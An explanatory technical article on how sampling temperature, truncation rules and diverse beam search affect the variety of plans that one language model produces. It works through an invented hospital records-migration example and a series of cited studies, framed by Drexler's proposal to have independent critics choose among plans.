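# Sampling temperature, diverse decoding and quality-diversity search as sources of different plans from one AI model

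## Why one model is asked for several plans

A large language model is a program that continues a text. Given a description of a task, it can draft a plan, which is a proposed course of action, in prose or code, that someone can evaluate before anyone acts on it. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt will usually produce a different text each time, and a user can collect ten or a thousand candidate plans and keep one. Techniques for making the collection more varied come from text generation and evolutionary computing. They vary different things, some of which don't affect whether a plan works.

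### Proposing and choosing

One argument for collecting several plans comes from AI safety. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* proposes an alternative to the familiar picture of a single powerful agent that forms its plans in private and then carries them out. An open agency separates planning from execution. Generative models receive a goal as a prompt and return diverse plans. Independent critics compare the plans and help select one, and most of the others are discarded. Other systems carry out the selected plan in limited steps with a budget and a schedule, and monitoring guides revisions. Others must be able to read the plans, and Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection.

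Choosing among several plans protects against a flaw only if at least one of them avoids it. If every plan has the same flaw, an evaluator (the program, model or person that scores the plans) that notices it can reject them all, which has some value, but has no better plan to choose. An evaluator that misses the flaw will approve a flawed plan whichever one scores highest.

The open agency model describes roles and leaves open which systems fill them, so a single model could supply the whole batch of plans. There is also reason to expect variety from one model. Drexler's follow-up essay *Role Architectures* points out that a language model learns from the writing of people of many professions, purposes and cultures, and so does not reproduce one particular author's thinking. Other texts lean towards using several models. Drexler's later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, has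 multiple competing systems draft the plans. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, expect deep intellectual breakthroughs from groups of AI agents that approach a question differently, rather than from one superintelligent agent. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler argues that collusion becomes harder as the actors' capabilities, knowledge, situations and roles diverge. Collusion is a different worry from two plans sharing an honest mistake, but two drafts from one model come from the same capabilities and knowledge, which gives little reassurance about either.

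A commenter on Drexler's post doubted that generating and selecting proposals contributes much of the value. A proposal for an advanced task contains at least kilobytes of information. Even if people could read four billion proposals, picking one would convey only log₂(4 × 10⁹), or about 32 bits, about what they want. The commenter would rather have evaluators compare two proposals at a time over many rounds, since every comparison adds information. This objection seems right when selection is meant to tell a system what people want, but it is weaker when selection is meant to filter out faults. Avoiding a date known to be bad for a risky operation takes very little information, provided that at least one proposal uses another date.

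### How one model produces many plans

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A random draw picks one token, the program appends it, and the step repeats until the plan is complete. The probability of a whole plan is therefore a product:

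P(plan | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Most of these draws settle small matters, such as whether to write "staff" or "personnel". A few are forks, positions where different tokens lead to different strategies. A plan's strategy is its main approach, which stays the same when somebody rewords the plan. Once a draft has begun "Over the first weekend in May", every later token depends on that opening, so the rest will most likely describe a weekend's work.

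Repeated sampling is the simplest way to get many plans: run this process again and again with the same model and prompt, with no draft influencing another. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, did so up to 10,000 times per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. Their main measure was coverage, the chance that at least one of k outputs is correct, which programmers also know as pass@k. To estimate it for one problem, they drew N samples, counted the number C that were correct, and calculated the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain a correct one:

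pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

If two of ten samples are correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no correct sample, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The reported score is the average over all problems.

On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues from GitHub, Brown and colleagues raised coverage from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250, using a model called DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. Those scores are now dated, but the method has not changed, and a correct sample is still useful only to someone who can identify it. Unit tests can roughly do that for code, though on 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems they gave inconsistent results for the same solution. On mathematics word problems, where no such tests existed, coverage for a small Llama model rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, choosing an answer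 by majority vote or with a learned scoring model improved the success rate at most from 40.50% to 41.41%.

A plan for an organisation is more like the word problems than the code, because nobody can run it against a test suite before it is carried out. An evaluator has to foresee where it would go wrong. For such plans, coverage is the upper limit on what choosing among them can achieve, and the actual result may be well below it.

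Drafts sampled repeatedly from one model are independent in the sense that no draft affects the next, but their failures can still be related. All the drafts come from the same set of probabilities, so if the model has learned something false about hospitals, or if the prompt leaves out an important fact, the same error can appear in every draft.

Developers shape those probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. Post-training then adjusts it using examples, human preferences or rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematics answer is right. This second stage can narrow the range of strategies the model uses. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on mathematics with checkable rewards. The smaller model's single-attempt accuracy on olympiad problems rose from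 15.19% to 27.81%. On a separate set of problems that allow several approaches, the average number of distinct approaches among 16 of its correct solutions fell from 2.302 to 1.786. For the larger model, accuracy rose from 19.10% to 37.08% and the number of approaches fell from 1.956 to 1.761. So the version people use may lack some of the variety the model learned from the many people who wrote its training text. The experiment doesn't show whether plans narrow in the same way, because Lee and colleagues studied only mathematics and left open-ended planning to later work.

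### Wording, strategy and failure

An invented example will serve from here on. A hospital has to move its patient records to a new computer system, and its managers ask a language model for a plan. The model can open its answer with any of three strategies:

| Strategy | What the hospital does | Probability that the model opens with it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Moves all the records in one weekend | 0.96 |
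| B | Moves the records ward by ward | 0.03 |
| C | Runs both systems side by side for a month | 0.01 |

Two things could go wrong. The supplier of the new system might have an outage on the weekend of the move, which would cause A to fail but not B. Or the patient identifiers in the old system might not match those in the new one, which would cause all three strategies to fail because they all depend on a match.

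Two plans from this model can differ only in wording. One draft of A uses the word "cutover" and gives a numbered timetable, while another describes the same weekend in paragraphs, and the managers gain nothing from having both. A and B, by contrast, differ in strategy. Plans can also differ in the situations in which they fail. When two plans fail in the same situation, that event is a shared failure, and a careful evaluator would want plans with few shared failures.

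Wording is the easiest of these to measure, but it is a poor measure of strategy. Lee and colleagues asked people with engineering-related degrees to judge 80 pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems. Two solutions counted as different approaches if they differed in the mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem, or in the point of view (such as coordinates instead of classical geometry). Two annotators labelled each pair and agreed on 80% of them. Common automatic measures, which compare word sequences or numerical representations of meaning, matched these judgements poorly. After light rewording, two solutions with the same approach could score as less similar than two with different approaches. This was partly because correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text whatever their approach, such as the restated conditions and the common setup. Hospital plans would presumably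 share text too, since all of them will mention backups, staff training and a help desk.

In software tasks, too, outputs that vary on the surface may not differ in useful ways, though this depends on the task. Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, object that pass@k reduces a set of outputs to a single success. They instead counted distinct useful results on five tasks where a program can check both validity and distinctness. They then ranked 24 combinations of model and settings by that count, and again by how much the outputs varied on the surface. For repairs to security flaws in code, the top fives of the two rankings did not overlap, and the five combinations with the most surface variety fell on average 25% short of the best count. For test inputs that expose bugs, the shortfall was only 3.2%. None of the five tasks involved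 planning.

A difference in strategy is more useful, but plans with different strategies can still fail for the same reason. In the hospital example, if the managers draw ten plans independently, the chance that all ten are versions of A is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. The chance that at least one is a version of B, and so would survive the outage, is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. With a hundred draws it is about 95%, so more sampling helps against the outage, though wastefully. But no number of draws will produce a plan that survives the identifier mismatch, because A, B and C all depend on the same thing.

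Variety of strategy can still help. Lee and colleagues compared sets of solutions that had the same size and expected quality per solution but covered different numbers of approaches. Sets with more approaches did better, both when any correct solution counted and when a vote or a scoring model had to choose the answer. Because individual solutions were equally good on average, the more varied sets could contain a correct one more often only if their failures overlapped less. But the researchers used only problems for which they had already confirmed at least three approaches that reach the right answer, which in effect excluded problems where every known approach fails together. The hospital's managers have no such screening, and the mismatch is a problem where every known approach fails together.

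Plans with the same strategy can also differ in what makes them fail. Suppose one draft of A has the hospital check all identifiers a month ahead and correct the mismatches before the weekend. This draft would still fail in an outage, but it would survive the mismatch that makes the ordinary versions of A, B and C fail. A method that sorts plans by their main approach would group it with the other versions of A and might well discard it as a duplicate.

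Brown and colleagues used a positive sampling temperature as their only source of variety, and suggested that higher-level methods might add more variety. Raising the temperature flattens the model's probabilities for the next token, so unlikely tokens come up more often. Diverse beam search builds several outputs in groups and penalises later groups for repeating earlier ones. Quality-diversity search keeps an archive of good candidates that differ along chosen features, and uses them to produce new ones.

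## What sampling temperature changes in a plan

Sampling temperature is a single number, T. Before each random draw, the program that runs the model raises every token's probability to the power 1/T. It then divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

new probability of token i = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

At T = 1 the model's token probabilities are unchanged. Above 1 they move closer together, and at an extremely high temperature every token in the vocabulary would be almost equally likely. Below 1 the most likely token has a larger share of the probability, and at T = 0 it is always chosen. Temperature changes the odds between tokens but not their ranking. In the hospital example, the model at T = 1 is 32 times as likely to open with strategy A (all records in one weekend) as with strategy B (ward by ward). At T = 2 the ratio falls to the square root of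 32, or about 5.7.

| T | A: one weekend | B: ward by ward | C: both systems for a month | Chance that ten plans include B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.996 | 0.003 | 0.0005 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.960 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.872 | 0.087 | 0.042 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.782 | 0.138 | 0.080 | 91% |

At this one token, raising the temperature gives the managers the variety they want. In ten drafts at T = 2, they would very probably see a second strategy. In ten drafts at T = 0.6, which researchers often use with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models, they would almost certainly see only strategy A. The extra variety helps against an outage but not against mismatched identifiers.

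### Forks

The table treats the choice of strategy as a single draw at a single token. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines such a fork more exactly, as a token whose value sharply limits what the finished text can mean. Its example is a short program that can use either the numpy or the statistics library in Python. Both versions answer the request but behave slightly differently, and the line that names the library determines which version the user gets.

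Earlier researchers looked for forks by measuring entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible tokens, which is highest when all tokens are equally likely. The hospital's fork has low entropy, about 0.19 at T = 1 compared with a maximum of 1.10 for three options, because the model is nearly certain to choose A. A search for uncertain positions could easily miss this fork, even though it determines the rest of the plan. The forks where the model is most confident may be the most important ones for someone who wants different plans.

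Temperature can change a choice only if it is still open when the model reaches it. Olausson and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. A common rule fills the blanks where the model is most confident first. In the Python example, this fills in details in the body of the program first, and then only one library fits. In the researchers' idealised account, raising the token temperature can't prevent this, because it doesn't change the order of filling. When they made the order partly random, coverage on four mathematics and coding benchmarks recovered to near that of left-to-right generation in all but one of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

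Most language models write from left to right and don't have this particular problem, but they may have a similar one. A model that reasons at length before answering may settle on a weekend move early in its reasoning. It has then already made the decision when it starts writing the plan, so a higher temperature at that point would mostly change how the plan begins.

### One setting for every token

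The managers want more variety at one token, but T applies to every token. Suppose the plan is 800 tokens long. At an ordinary step, one token is clearly right, and 1,000 unsuitable tokens, such as stray words or fragments of computer code, each have a probability of 0.0000001 at T = 1. Their combined probability is then 0.01%, and about 92% of plans will contain none of them. At T = 1.5 the combined probability rises to about 2%, so a typical plan will contain about 17 unsuitable tokens. At T = 2 it is about 24%, which makes the plan unusable.

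A small increase in temperature can do more harm than good, because the formula treats all unlikely tokens alike, whether they begin a rare strategy or are mistakes. Raising T from 1 to 1.2 increases the chance that a draft opens with B or C from 4% to about 7%, but it cuts the share of drafts without an unsuitable token from 92% to about 31%. If the managers draw ten drafts, the chance that at least one opens with B or C and has no unsuitable token falls from about 31% to about 20%. These figures depend on invented numbers, and a model with fewer or rarer unsuitable tokens could gain from the same increase. A model can also recover from one odd word.

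Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, analyse this conflict in general terms. They compare a model with a reference distribution, an idealised source of acceptable texts. Precision is the share of the model's outputs that are plausible under the reference. Recall is the share of the reference that the model covers. Recall is closer than raw variety to what a collector of plans wants, since gibberish adds nothing to it. Their theorem puts a ceiling on recall:

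recall ≤ (1/λ) × (number of acceptable texts ÷ number of possible texts) × e^(ZL/T)

L is the length of the text in tokens, and Z is the largest gap between the raw scores the model gives any two tokens. λ sets how much probability the model must give a text, relative to the reference, for the text to count in full. As T rises, the exponential term shrinks towards 1, and the ceiling falls towards the tiny proportion of token sequences that are acceptable texts. At ordinary temperatures the exponential is usually so large that the ceiling rules out very little, so the theorem mainly describes what happens at very high temperatures.

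Their second argument applies more directly to plans. They imagine a model that is right everywhere except at two positions. At one, it gives some acceptable tokens too little probability, much as the hospital's model does with B and C. At the other, it gives a little probability to unacceptable tokens. Raising the temperature improves the first position and worsens the second. Precision keeps falling as the temperature rises, while recall typically rises to a peak and then falls below its value at T = 1. The fall in recall follows if the vocabulary is much larger than the set of acceptable tokens, or if the model was already a good approximation.

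Verine and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on 165 hard programming problems from CodeContests, at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. Their proxy for precision was pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, and their proxy for recall was the gain from pass@1 to pass@100. Lower temperatures generally raised precision and reduced recall. Raising the temperature improved recall little or not at all before recall fell, and they found the same in story writing. But recall rose clearly with temperature before collapsing in a toy task, where a small model had to produce correct multiplications and had seen some numbers too rarely in training.

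The recall measure for programming would give zero to a model that solved every problem at the first attempt, since further attempts could add nothing. It measures whether the added variety was useful, but like any pass@k score, it doesn't measure how many strategies appeared. In code, the added variety mostly wasn't useful. An odd word does less harm to a plan than to a program, so plans might be sampled at a somewhat higher temperature before quality falls.

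Verine and colleagues conclude that a model needs training for recall before changing the temperature can have much effect. They changed the training objective to put less emphasis on texts to which the model already assigns high probability. For a small story-writing model, one such objective raised recall from 8.9 to 12.6 and barely changed precision, which went from 81.4 to 81.3. For a larger model, the same approach raised recall from 4.4 to 26.9 but lowered precision from 83.3 to 57.1. Only people who can retrain the model can use this approach.

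### Truncation

The usual fix is truncation, which removes unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p truncation keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. Min-p truncation keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's probability. With either method, the program then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

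Top-p and min-p can both remove every strategy except the most likely one. With top-p at 0.95 and T = 1, strategy A has a probability of 0.96, which already exceeds the threshold, so the program discards B and C. Even ten thousand drafts would then all use A. Min-p at 0.05 also leaves only A, because its cut-off is 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.048 and B has a probability of only 0.03.

The order of the two operations, which depends on the software running the model, also matters. The following table applies the rules to the hospital's fork and to the ordinary step with 1,000 unsuitable tokens.

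| Operations, in order | Openings left at the fork | Unsuitable tokens at an ordinary step |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 only | A 78%, B 14%, C 8% | 24% |
| Top-p 0.95, then T = 2 | A 100% | none |
| T = 2, then top-p 0.95 | A 78%, B 14%, C 8% | 20% |
| Top-p 0.995, then T = 2 | A 78%, B 14%, C 8% | none |
| Min-p 0.05, then T = 2 | A 100% | none |
| T = 2, then min-p 0.05 | A 78%, B 14%, C 8% | none |

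Applying a strict top-p rule before the temperature leaves only one option at the fork, so the temperature has no effect there. Applying the temperature first keeps more than one option, but it also makes so many unsuitable tokens more likely that top-p keeps about 790 of them to reach its total of 0.95. Min-p works better because it keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's, instead of adding up a total. Changing the order under min-p only changes the threshold, since a fraction m applied after temperature T keeps the same tokens as a fraction m^T applied before it. A fraction of 0.05 after T = 2 is therefore equivalent to 0.0025 before it, which is low enough to keep C but far too high for the unsuitable tokens.

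Two of the settings in the table give the managers everything they want, but only because the invented numbers leave a wide gap between a rare strategy, at 1%, and a mistake, at one in ten million. Real models may not leave such a gap. When Verine and colleagues used top-p to estimate how many tokens are acceptable at a typical step of a programming answer, raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 increased the share of the vocabulary kept from 0.08% to 8.08%, about a hundredfold. Truncation can make a high temperature safe to use, but it doesn't identify which tokens begin good strategies. A strategy that the model opens with once in a thousand drafts could easily rank among the nonsense.

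### Stories, conversations and open-ended questions

Programming tests check only whether an answer works. Several recent studies examined content instead, in types of writing that share some features with plans.

A story's plot survives rewording, much as a plan's strategy does. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) had models write stories from 44 prompts collected from an online forum. A judge then compared two candidate stories with a reference story and chose the one with the closer narrative. A model's self-similarity is how often the judge chose a story from the same model as the reference over one from another source. For the temperature test, the judge was a small trained model that agreed with human annotators on 77% of a sample of 100 comparisons.

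Thennal D K and Hatzel tested three versions of one open model, OLMo 3 7B, saved at successive stages of post-training. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the self-similarity of the first version, which had learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), from 99.2% to 76.9%. Temperature hardly affected the other two, which had been trained further on preferences and then on rewards. This fits the idea that later post-training concentrates probability on a few options. Changing top-p between 0.85 and 1.0 had no consistent effect on any of the three.

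These rates are relative, so a fall from 99.2% to 76.9% means the judge more often found another source's story closer. That could be because the model's own plots had become more varied or because they had become more like the other sources' plots. The test also stopped at T = 1.0, so it only compares very cautious sampling with ordinary sampling. The result suggests that someone asking a fully post-trained model for plans shouldn't expect a new main idea from changing the temperature between 0.2 and 1.0.

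Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested higher temperatures in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. In their temperature test, three copies of a model talked to one another for 200 rounds with no assigned task, at a T of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 or 2. They cut the transcripts into blocks of ten rounds, converted each block into a numerical representation of its meaning, and measured the distances between blocks. Between T = 0 and T = 2, the number of different words grew about 36-fold for Phi-4 and 21-fold for GPT-4-mini. But the distance in meaning from the start of the same conversation shrank from 0.15 to 0.02 for Phi-4 and from 0.11 to 0.03 for GPT-4-mini. The distance between separate conversations also shrank, from 0.45 to 0.02 for Phi-4 and from 0.27 to 0.04 for GPT-4-mini.

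Between those extremes, movement within a conversation roughly rose and then fell as temperature increased, peaking at middling temperatures. Kong and colleagues warn against concluding that higher temperatures generally reduce variety of meaning. The transcripts at T = 2 contain long stretches of broken text that mix words from several languages with bits of code. The program that measures meaning may score all broken text as similar, which would explain why it rated conversations with so little meaning in common as nearly identical.

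For a manager who draws ten separate plans, the distance between separate conversations matters more than drift within one. That distance didn't change steadily with temperature, and its pattern varied from model to model. For Phi-4 and GPT-4-mini, it was larger at T = 0, where there are no random draws, than at some higher temperatures. The conversations still differed at T = 0 because each copy of the model was given a different name and identifier at the start, and these small differences grew as the conversation went on. The effect would probably be weaker for plans, which don't usually go through 200 rounds of conversation. Even so, a slight change in the prompt sometimes separated the outputs more than random sampling did.

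Xu and Zhang (2026) apply the same idea more deliberately in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*. They used models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They inserted a short opening phrase in a language such as Hebrew or Norwegian to get the model to reason in that language, then had it answer in English. They collected 15 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions. A classifier grouped answers that served the same purpose, and the score was the number of groups divided by 15. At T = 0.6, Qwen3-8B scored 28.55%, or about four different answers out of 15, when it reasoned only in English. It scored 43.73%, or between six and seven, when it reasoned in a different language for each answer.

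On open-ended questions, raising the temperature increased variety whether the models reasoned in English or in mixed languages, but mixed languages at T = 1.0 produced about as much variety as English at T = 2.0. These questions resemble requests for plans in having no single right answer, though many are much shorter tasks. On multiple-choice questions about cultural knowledge and values, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 had little effect on three of the four models, and in one case the spread of answers narrowed slightly. Reasoning in mixed languages widened the spread for all four. The results suggest that a user who can change the model's starting point in some other way can get the same variety without the risks of a very high temperature.

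The results are more favourable to temperature in the test closest to planning. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) included problems in which a model must reach a goal with unusual uses of everyday objects, one step at a time. At each step they drew ten candidate next steps, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the entropy of the groups. Rewording alone doesn't raise the entropy, because a reworded step joins an existing group. The average entropy rose with temperature across the models they tried. In a separate check on 50 problems, entropy was a better match than counts of repeated words for people's judgements of which model had the broader ideas.

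That is evidence that temperature can change what a plan proposes as well as how it is worded, but only for single steps. After each measurement, the researchers added the most likely continuation to the solution and carried on from there, so the ten alternatives never grew into ten complete plans. Two different next steps can belong to the same strategy. An absurd step also forms its own group and raises the score, which does not measure quality; the researchers judged that separately, on the finished solutions. At the hospital's fork, the temperature formula alone would raise the same kind of entropy from 0.19 at T = 1 to 0.67 at T = 2. It is unclear how many of the additional openings would lead to a complete, workable plan.

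### Several temperatures on the same problem

The strongest case for varying temperature comes from mathematics. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) had small Qwen3 models attempt sets of problems with checkable answers at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, with 1,024 attempts per problem at every setting above zero. Average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature. But on some hard problems, the models produced a correct answer at one temperature and none at another, and no single temperature was best for all of these problems.

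Pooling the temperatures therefore raised coverage. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B solved 60.0% at T = 0.6 and 73.3% with all temperatures pooled, a gain of 13.3 points, or four problems. The average gain over four model sizes and five problem sets was 7.3 points. Because the pool had about twelve times as many attempts, Wu and colleagues also ran 13,312 attempts per problem at T = 0.7 alone, slightly more than the pool had. This solved no more problems than 1,024 attempts at the same temperature, and two fewer than the pool, a difference of 6.67 points. Since the extra attempts added nothing, this lead is probably smaller than 13.3 points because 0.7 was a better single temperature than 0.6.

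That could reflect new strategies or luckier execution of familiar ones. Wu and colleagues describe one problem in detail, which is to count the zeros of sin(7π sin(5x)) between 0 and 2π. There is essentially one correct way to solve it, which is to find the values of x at which sin(5x) is a multiple of one seventh and count them. Two of the 1,024 attempts did this at T = 0.7, but none did at T = 0.9, where typical attempts guessed from a list of approximate crossing points.

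The successful attempts used a different approach from the failed ones, so the example involves strategy as well as execution. But the rare strategy appeared at the lower temperature, which doesn't fit well with the idea that higher temperatures produce unusual approaches. This may be chance, though. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both settings, a batch of 1,024 attempts would contain no successes about 14% of the time.

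Chance is a weaker explanation for the two problems that remained unsolved after 13,312 attempts at one temperature, but it can't be ruled out. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success at every temperature, the probability that 13,312 attempts at one setting all fail while a separate 12,288 spread over twelve settings include a success is about 19%. One or two such cases would not be surprising in a set with several very hard problems. Lucky guesses of the final number are a less likely cause, because the researchers had GPT-5 check the reasoning on every problem where a model's average accuracy was below 3%. This check found invalid reasoning behind the additional problems that the model had appeared to solve with more attempts at one temperature.

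Lee and colleagues sorted correct mathematics solutions by approach when they studied post-training. Doing the same for equal numbers of attempts at each temperature would help to settle whether a higher temperature produces more strategies. Wu and colleagues counted solved problems and did not sort the solutions by approach. Their result supports the claim that changing the temperature can change which difficult problems a model solves, but it gives little reason to expect more strategies in a set of plans. They also found no consistent link between higher temperatures and better reasoning.

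With their method, spreading a fixed number of attempts over several temperatures did about as well as using one temperature when the number was small, and better when it was large. As a precaution, a manager who wants ten plans could generate them at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.2, and would probably lose little by doing so. But the large gains came from thousands of attempts and a checker that could recognise a single correct one, which an organisation comparing plans does not have.

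Filtering attempts by the model's own confidence would not replace the checker. On easy problems, Wu and colleagues found that correct attempts had lower average entropy than incorrect ones, so discarding the most uncertain attempts would have helped. On a hard problem with only two correct attempts, these didn't reliably have low entropy. Such a filter could discard the one unusual plan that works along with rambling drafts.

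### Access to the setting

Temperature is applied outside the model, to the probabilities that the model produces. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can therefore choose any temperature and truncation rule, and the order in which the two are applied. When a company provides the model as a service, it can fix the temperature, restrict its range, or accept a value and ignore it, and it can treat a reasoning model differently from its other models. Only the provider's current documentation for the particular model reliably describes how it handles temperature.

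This also limits how far the results apply to the leading systems. Wu and colleagues, Xu and Zhang, and Verine and colleagues all worked with open-weight models, most of them small. Thennal D K and Hatzel included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in their main comparison of stories but varied the temperature only for the OLMo models. A large reasoning model with much more post-training might respond less to temperature, as the two later OLMo versions did.

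Users who can't set the temperature can still vary the prompt. A hosted service may not let them use Xu and Zhang's method exactly as described, because it requires inserting words into the model's reasoning. But the conversations Kong and colleagues ran at T = 0 diverged after differences as small as a name, and the hospital's managers could make a much larger change by asking for one plan that avoids a weekend move.

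## Diverse beam search and its penalties for similarity

Repeated sampling can produce the same draft more than once at any temperature. A decoder (the program that turns a model's token probabilities into text) can instead build several drafts at the same time and lower the score of any draft that resembles the others. Diverse beam search does this by penalizing words already used in other drafts. It is a variant of beam search, an older procedure that tends to produce near-copies.

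### Ordinary beam search

Beam search looks for highly probable texts. It keeps a fixed number of partial drafts, known as beams. At each step it extends every beam with every possible next token, adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each extended draft, and keeps the drafts with the highest totals. It makes no random draws, so the same prompt always gives the same drafts.

Suppose the managers run beam search with three beams. After the opening, the beams hold strategies A, B and C, with probabilities 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. Three wordings could follow A's opening, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The extended drafts of A have probabilities of 0.48, 0.29 and 0.19, while no draft of B or C can exceed 0.03. Beam search therefore drops B and C at the second step, and the managers receive three weekend plans that differ by a few words. With repeated sampling, 4% of drafts would have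 opened with B or C.

*Diverse Beam Search* (Vijayakumar, Cogswell et al., 2016) describes the same pattern in image captions, where most of the finished texts descend from a single high-scoring beam. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes beam search as a good fit for translation and summarisation, where the length of the output is fairly predictable, and a poorer one for dialogue and stories. The length of a plan, like that of a story, is harder to predict.

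### Groups and penalties

Diverse beam search divides the beams into groups, which take turns at every token position. Group 1 takes an ordinary beam-search step. Group 2 then does the same, but with a penalty for overlap with group 1. Group 3 has a penalty for overlap with groups 1 and 2, and so on. Once the last group has added its token, group 1 moves to the next position. The score for each possible extension is:

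score = log-probability of the draft − λ × overlap with earlier groups

The number λ sets the penalty's strength. At λ = 0 all the groups would produce identical drafts. Vijayakumar and colleagues usually gave each group a single beam, because they found that using more groups increased exploration. The penalty never applies to group 1, so the set always includes the drafts that an ordinary beam search of that group's size would find.

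They tried four ways of measuring overlap:

| Measure | What it penalises | How similar plans can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming | The same token at the same position, once for each earlier use | One extra word shifts all later positions |
| Cumulative | The same, but less and less as two drafts diverge | Drafts that already differ in wording have little penalty left |
| N-gram | The same run of words anywhere in the draft | Different words for the same step |
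| Word embeddings | Words with similar meanings as well as exact repeats | The same approach described through different details |

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, chosen so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. Despite its simplicity, the Hamming measure gave the best results in the caption experiments.

### One step worked through

Suppose the hospital's plan opens with a verb. "Begin" has a probability of 0.70 and "Start" has 0.25, and both lead to a weekend move. "Pilot" has 0.05 and leads to a trial on one ward. The search uses three groups of one beam each, the Hamming measure, and a λ of 2. The table gives the scores, calculated with natural logarithms.

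| Token | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin | −0.36 | −2.36 | −2.36 |
| Start | −1.39 | −1.39 | −3.39 |
| Pilot | −3.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Highest score | Begin | Start | Begin |

Group 2 avoids "Begin" by choosing a synonym, "Start". For group 3, "Begin" and "Start" both have a penalty of 2, and "Begin" still scores higher than "Pilot". Group 3 chooses "Pilot" only if λ is greater than ln(0.70 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.64.

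Adding groups would also help, because the penalty grows each time an earlier group uses a token. At λ = 2, a fourth group would take "Pilot". But Vijayakumar and colleagues found that λ values between 0.2 and 0.8 worked well for most tasks. "Pilot" first appears in the eighth group at 0.8, in the eleventh at 0.5, and in the twenty-fourth at 0.2.

A λ of 2.64 also applies to every later token. Subtracting 2.64 from a log-probability is the same as dividing the probability by 14. If groups 1 and 2 both have the word "records" at some position, the penalty divides its probability by 196 for group 3. Even if "records" had a probability of 99% there, any alternative with a probability above about 0.5% will replace it. Vijayakumar and colleagues report that an excessive λ leads to ungrammatical text.

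A penalty on tokens therefore changes the strategy only where a penalised token is also the one that decides between strategies. In this example that token is the first word, which is the most favourable case. If the model usually opens with "Here is a migration plan", the penalty will first produce variants such as "Below is a migration plan". By the time the drafts reach the choice of strategy, they may be out of step by a word or two, and two groups can then both choose the weekend without any Hamming overlap. Vijayakumar and colleagues observed that the first few words strongly affect how different the outputs become, but their outputs were captions and single sentences, and an 800-token plan has far more places where the penalty can change the wording without changing the strategy.

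### Results from 2016

The original experiments used small recurrent networks, so they are now mainly of historical interest. With 20 captions per image on the COCO collection of photographs, diverse beam search raised the number of distinct four-word sequences, relative to the words written, from 5.67 to 13.44. The best caption's score, on a measure that compares its content with captions written by people, rose from 27.34 to 28.09. In English-to-French translation, distinct four-word sequences rose from 3.23 to 5.54, and the best translation's score rose from 18.44 to 18.77. Variety of wording thus grew by 137% in captioning and 72% in translation, while the best output's score improved by less than 3% in both.

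In a comparison with ordinary beam search, rather than random sampling, people preferred the diverse captions 60% of the time overall. For simple images, they had no clear preference, but for the most complex ones they chose the diverse captions about 83% of the time. Plans for complicated organisations might benefit similarly, but a caption can be different just by mentioning another object in the picture.

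### Tests on current language models

Few tests of diverse beam search use current models, and most of those include it only as a baseline for a newer method. The most informative are in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, for which Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) drew 16 answers per problem from two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B, on three tasks with many valid answers. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. Each problem has at least four kinds of solution, and rearranged versions of the same calculation count as one kind, so the score comes close to counting strategies. In Forward Synthesis, the model predicts the products of a chemical reaction, and the score is the size of the largest set of clearly dissimilar molecules. In TestCaseGen, the model writes tests for a program, and one score is the share of the program's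 branches that the correct tests run through.

| Task and model | Repeated sampling, T = 1 | Repeated sampling, T = 1.5 | Diverse beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Game of 24, GPT-OSS-120B | 62.1% | 67.0% | 63.2% |
| Forward Synthesis, Qwen3-8B | 7.63 | 7.13 | 7.78 |
| Forward Synthesis, GPT-OSS-120B | 3.26 | 2.42 | 3.29 |
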